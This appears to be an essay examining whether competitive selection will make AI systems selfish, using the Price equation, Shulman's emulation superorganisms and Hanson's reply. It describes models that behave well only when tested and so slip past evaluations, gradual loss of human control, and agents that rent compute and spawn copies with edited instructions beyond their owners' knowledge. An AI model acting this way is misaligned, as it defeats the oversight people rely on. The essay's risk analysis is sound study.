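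Hendrycks thinks competition is already eroding safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its moves were much harder to explain. Language models learned arithmetic and programming without anyone planning it. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

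This history shows that developers will give up a safety property to get better performance, but it is weaker evidence that AIs are becoming selfish. Nearly all the lost transparency came from one change, the move to neural networks, so the later steps aren't independent examples. Customers have also rewarded some good behaviour, such as following instructions.

One objection is that people decide which AIs to copy, much as farmers decide which cattle to breed. Hendrycks replies that competition leaves developers little choice, because one that selects for unselfishness will lose business to one that doesn't. That seems right when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, or when the buyer can't see it. It is less convincing when the harm falls on the buyer and the buyer can see it, since nobody wants an accounting program that steals from them.

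Hidden faults are a harder problem, because testing can favour them. Suppose 90 of 1,000 candidate models misbehave openly, and another 10 behave well only when they think they are being tested. If the tests catch nine tenths of the first group and none of the second, 9 openly bad models and all 10 hidden ones get through, so the hidden ones are now more than half of the bad models. Repeating the same tests removes most of the 9 but still misses all 10 hidden ones.

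Animals evolve to help one another, but Hendrycks doubts the same mechanisms would protect people. AIs might trade favours among themselves, but people would have little to offer a far more capable AI, just as ravens have little to offer people. AIs that evolved to help their relatives wouldn't help people either, because AIs would be much more closely related to one another.

### Why a slow takeoff could be the dangerous case

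Hendrycks expects many AIs because he expects them to spread and improve gradually. On this view, a slow takeoff is bad for people in the long run. As AI learns to do all intellectual work, anyone with money can buy thinking as they now buy electricity, and employers no longer need people. People who own shares in the machine economy could live well for a time because it would grow very fast. But they would depend on much more capable beings to respect their property forever, even when those beings were short of resources.

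Such a population of AIs might evolve more like bacteria than like animals. Bacteria multiply until they run out of food, and they can pick up genes from unrelated neighbours. AIs could copy themselves in moments and exchange parts of their minds, so a trait that helped one lineage could soon turn up in others. Any safety measure that slowed its owner down would tend to disappear. A few large developers with comfortable profits can afford safety measures that ten thousand small ones barely covering their costs cannot.

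If selection were the only danger, a single ruler with good aims would be safest, followed by a few models that everybody used. But a single ruler has to have good aims from the start. With many AIs, people can learn from a bad one before they build the next, and a well-behaved majority might contain it, as societies contain criminals. Having many powers therefore makes an early mistake less disastrous but a gradual loss of control more likely.

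The strength of selection also depends on the number of powers. Five great powers can watch one another and negotiate, and the outcome depends a good deal on what each of them wants. Among a billion small agents, no single agent's plans matter much, and the fastest-growing kinds take over. If force of numbers keeps the world multipolar, the world probably looks more like the second case, so the large numbers that prevent a singleton also strengthen selection.

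### What a difference of one point does

Suppose two lineages of AIs grow at continuous rates of 10% and 11% per period. After t periods, the faster one has gained on the slower one by a factor of

e^((0.11 − 0.10) · t)

This reaches 100 after about 460 periods, which is more than four centuries if a period is a year and 15 months if it is a day.

The slower lineage may be just as capable. Both might earn 11%, with one spending an eleventh of its earnings on looking after people and reinvesting the rest. It then grows at 10% and ends up a hundredth the size of its rival.

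This assumes that the cost of looking after people grows with the lineage. It might not, because a fixed number of people need roughly the same amount of food every year. If the cost starts at an eleventh of the lineage's earnings and never rises, it soon becomes a trivial share of them, and the rival never gets more than 1.1 times as large. The generous lineage might also postpone any spending that could wait. An agent that cares about the distant future can reinvest as much as its most ruthless competitor now and pursue its other aims later. Selection would then favour patience without removing those aims, although the lineage could not postpone feeding people.

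The calculation also assumes room to grow. By the time the ratio reaches 100, the slower lineage has grown by a factor of about 10^20, which is impossible on one planet. Once resources run out, if every power can defend what it holds, the shares stop changing. If powers can take resources from one another, the cost of keeping people alive becomes a permanent handicap, because earnings no longer outgrow it.

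### The Price equation

George Price published a general formula for this kind of change in 1970. It gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is an agent's value for the trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. Δz is the difference between an agent and its successors, and E means the average over all the agents. If successors are exactly like their parents, Δz is zero and only the first part remains:

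**change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄**

Suppose the trait is the share of its effort that an AI spends on spreading itself. Half the AIs spend 10% and leave two successors each, while the other half spend 20% and leave three. The average starts at 15%. The covariance is 2.5 percentage points and the average number of successors is 2.5, so the formula gives a rise of one point. Counting the successors gives the same answer, since two AIs at 10% and three at 20% average 16%.

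Selection has no lasting effect unless the AIs differ and their successors inherit the differences. If every AI spent 15%, the covariance would be zero and the average would never change, however fierce the competition. The average would also stay the same if the AIs differed but their successors didn't resemble them, because the second part of the full formula would cancel the first.

A little variation has a disproportionately small effect, because the response depends on the variance, which is the square of the typical difference. Suppose the AIs spend 14% and 16% instead of 10% and 20%, and each extra point of effort adds as many successors as before. The difference between the two kinds is a fifth as large, but the average rises by only 0.04 points, a twenty-fifth as much.

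Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that Darwin's logic doesn't depend on biology. He says that once Lewontin's conditions are met, the only question left is how intense the selection will be. But intensity matters a great deal, because two populations can both meet those conditions while one changes thousands of times as fast as the other.

### Agents that keep their goals

The main reply to the selection forecast is that advanced AIs may supply too little variation for selection to act on. An agent with a goal has a strong reason to make sure its successors share it, since a successor with other aims is a competitor. The agent could attach to each copy of itself a 256-bit fingerprint calculated from the whole file, and delete any copy that didn't match. Random damage would go undetected about once in 10^77 times, and the fingerprint takes up only 32 bytes.

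Such an agent wouldn't need mutations, because a superintelligence could find improvements much faster by designing them. Yudkowsky claimed in 2001 that a community of AIs could police its own mutations, which would add a second layer of protection as long as most members still had their original aims. The world would then never contain more different goals than AIs that people had built separately. Those AIs would hardly evolve, even if they fought one another.

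But the fingerprint protects only an AI that doesn't change. Learning alters the file, so the check would reject new learning as well as damage. The AI could take a new fingerprint after each lesson, but it would first have to work out whether the lesson had affected its aims.

Goals can also shift without any copying error. An AI that comes to understand the world better may interpret its old goals differently. Palladium gives the example of the American idea of liberty, which seemed clear in the eighteenth century and has become ambiguous partly because it succeeded. Those who expect goals to stay fixed answer that an AI would need only a few major upgrades before it spread, perhaps none, and could make each one very carefully. That is more plausible for an AI with no close rivals, because an AI that stops to check each change will fall behind rivals that upgrade every week without checking.

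Selection can decide the outcome even if every AI copies itself perfectly, because the AIs may differ from the start. Suppose people build 20 AIs with equal resources and different goals, and one of them cares only about expansion. If it grows one percentage point faster per period than the others, it will own half of all resources after about 294 periods.

But selection could only have acted on the original 20 goals, whereas biological evolution keeps producing new variants. If the other 19 AIs saw what was happening and adopted the same rate of expansion while keeping their own goals, the covariance between goals and growth would fall to zero, and so would the effect of selection. How well they could do this depends on whether they can delegate. An AI that can't trust its own copies to keep its goals has to expand more slowly or accept that some copies' goals will change.

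### Groups of identical copies

Selection might favour agents that preserve their goals. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He extended the argument to intelligent programs in general in a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

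Such a group could save a worker's state when the worker was most alert. For each short task, it would start a copy from that state and delete the copy when the task was done. No copy would get tired or bored, or last long enough for its values to drift. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape this arrangement, so groups of willing copies could do more work with the same computers and outbid everyone else for hardware.

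Superorganisms might also have an advantage in war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would face a 90% chance of death, but for a superorganism the loss would be little worse than the usual turnover, because it could soon replace the lost copies on captured hardware.

If Shulman is right, competition between groups would end most selection within them and might also end itself. Two groups that didn't trust each other could set up joint inspection teams, with members copied from both sides, and regularly restore the inspectors to a saved state so that nobody carried secrets home. Shulman thinks such arrangements could eventually join many groups into a singleton.

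The danger is that the groups' values could change before they form a singleton. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a group may have to accept an upgrade that makes its members more productive but might alter their values. If each upgrade has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that the original values survive 100 upgrades is about 13%. The groups that eventually formed a singleton might preserve their goals perfectly, but by then people might not recognise those goals.

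Hanson, who forecast an economy of competing emulations, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He pointed out that both evolution and human organisations achieve much more loyalty on a small scale than on a large one. The parts of a brain agree better than the members of a species, and teams agree better than nations. He doubted that a mind's values can be kept constant in a separate file while the rest adapts to local conditions. Copies that return to the same saved state can't build up experience of their different jobs, and what they learn may be hard to merge. He thought property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits of cooperation at a lower cost. He therefore expected organisations somewhat larger than today's, but nothing on the scale of a civilisation.

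Hanson is right that a group loses some learning if it resets its members every day to keep differences from building up. Shulman partly answers this by letting the group save a new state once a copy has learned something useful. Somebody then has to test each new version for loyalty, so the speed of testing limits how fast the group can learn.

Many current language models work somewhat like Shulman's emulations. A developer trains a model once and then runs a huge number of copies with the same fixed weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A conversation can affect what a copy does next, but it doesn't change the weights. Keeping the weights fixed prevents drift within a generation of models, but it has the drawback Hanson described.

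### Selection inside a single power

A singleton might not escape selection either, if selection can operate among the parts of one power. Palladium argues that any ruler large enough to control the world must divide its work among specialists, whose practical interests will conflict even if they agree on ultimate values. An outside threat can hold such factions together, but a singleton has no outside enemies. Its parts would therefore compete and occasionally go to war, and war would eliminate any values that didn't help them win.

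Hendrycks gives examples of this kind of conflict. In 2010, one part of the American government urged people to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. Gut bacteria help their host digest food, but they can multiply out of control when antibiotics kill their competitors.

Only the bacteria are an example of selection, because government departments may quarrel for decades but don't leave offspring that inherit their policies. For selection to occur inside a singleton, some of its parts must be able to get resources and make altered copies of themselves without permission. A ruler that controlled all copying could therefore have a lot of internal conflict while its parts evolved very little.

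Animal bodies show that this kind of control can work for a long time, though not perfectly. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, all descended from one. They specialise, and most divide only when the body's signals allow it. Cancer begins when a line of cells escapes these controls, and selection then favours the cells that multiply fastest. But a child starts from a single fertilised cell, so it doesn't normally inherit the competing cell lines in its parents' bodies. Restarting a group of programs from Shulman's saved states would likewise leave behind any competing lines that had developed among them.

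The mathematical results that Palladium also relies on don't show that stability is impossible, since engineers build many reliable things without proof that they will never fail. A singleton might last a million years without a guarantee of lasting forever.

A ruler could also change which traits selection favours, as Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Suppose people who only work grow their wealth at 11%, while people who also make time for music and friendship manage 10%. A tax of one eleventh on the first group's gains would make the two rates equal, and a higher tax would give the second group the advantage. A country that tried this alone would fall behind its neighbours, so the policy needs a singleton or an agreement that covers everyone. It also needs to start early, because those who only work will be harder to tax once they own nearly everything.

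### A few models copied many times

AI in 2026 meets Lewontin's conditions, but mostly at the level of models and methods. A million copies of one model with identical weights are a single variant, so the covariance between weights and success among them is zero, whichever copies get the most work. The differences that matter for selection are between models, and only a few companies can afford to build the best ones.

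Those models do have something like ancestry. Developers copy their competitors' ideas and sometimes train a new model on the output of an old one. Success varies, since customers abandon some models and companies give more computers to others. Selection could be quick even with few generations. If two designs start out equally common and the ratio of one to the other doubles with each new release, the first is more than a hundred times as common after seven releases.

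But people make most of these decisions, and with so few companies, a lot depends on chance. Suppose the richest developer happens to make sarcastic models, and they spread because it can afford to charge less. Sarcasm becomes more common even though it didn't help the models spread. Hendrycks himself adopts a stricter version of the conditions, in which a trait must be partly responsible for the success associated with it. With only five or six companies, it is hard to tell whether a trait contributed to success or a winner just happened to have it.

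The high cost of training the best models reduces variation further. Developers have explored only a small part of the range of possible minds, and the first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant of one of today's leading models. With less variation, the outcome depends more on what a few companies decide and less on selection.

Models that anyone can download allow more variation, because thousands of people can alter them. Most altered versions are weaker than the leading models, so they may not matter much while the leading models stay ahead. If the leading models stopped improving, or if training became very cheap, the altered versions would have time to catch up and multiply.

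Selection could also begin without any change to the weights. An AI agent is a model with written instructions, tools and saved notes. If agents could earn money, rent computers and start new agents with edited versions of their own instructions, the instructions would vary, pass from one agent to the next and affect how many successors each agent left. A new generation might take minutes rather than the months it takes to train a model. Text that made an agent better at getting copied would spread, even if nobody had written it for that purpose, and a fingerprint of the model's weights would not reveal the change.
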